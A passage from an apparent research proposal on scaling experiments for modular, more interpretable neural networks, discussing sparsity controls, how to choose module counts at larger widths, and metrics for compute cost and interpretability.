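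It would also need to compare each modular network with a non-modular one that has the same number of remaining weights, to control for sparsity. The BIMT and fixed-cluster experiments lacked this control.

It is hard to decide how many modules a wider layer should have. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons in four modules of 64, so that a quarter of the possible connections to the next layer run inside modules. If the width grows to 4,096 and the number of modules stays at four, the constraint is just as loose, but each module has 1,024 neurons and may be too large to study. Keeping the modules at 64 neurons requires 64 modules, and only 1.6 per cent of the possible connections run inside them. The penalty would then have to suppress more than 98 per cent of the connections, and the loss in performance might grow steeply. Studies should test both choices, because reporting only one could make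 the loss look stable or alarming.

At each size, the researchers should measure training time, memory use and the loss on text the model hasn't seen. To measure interpretability, they could find the smallest circuit for a fixed set of tasks, as OpenAI did, and apply the removal, run-alone and explanation tests to the modules. They could then calculate how much extra compute a modular network needs at each size to match an ordinary one's loss, and compare these amounts between networks that are equally easy to interpret.
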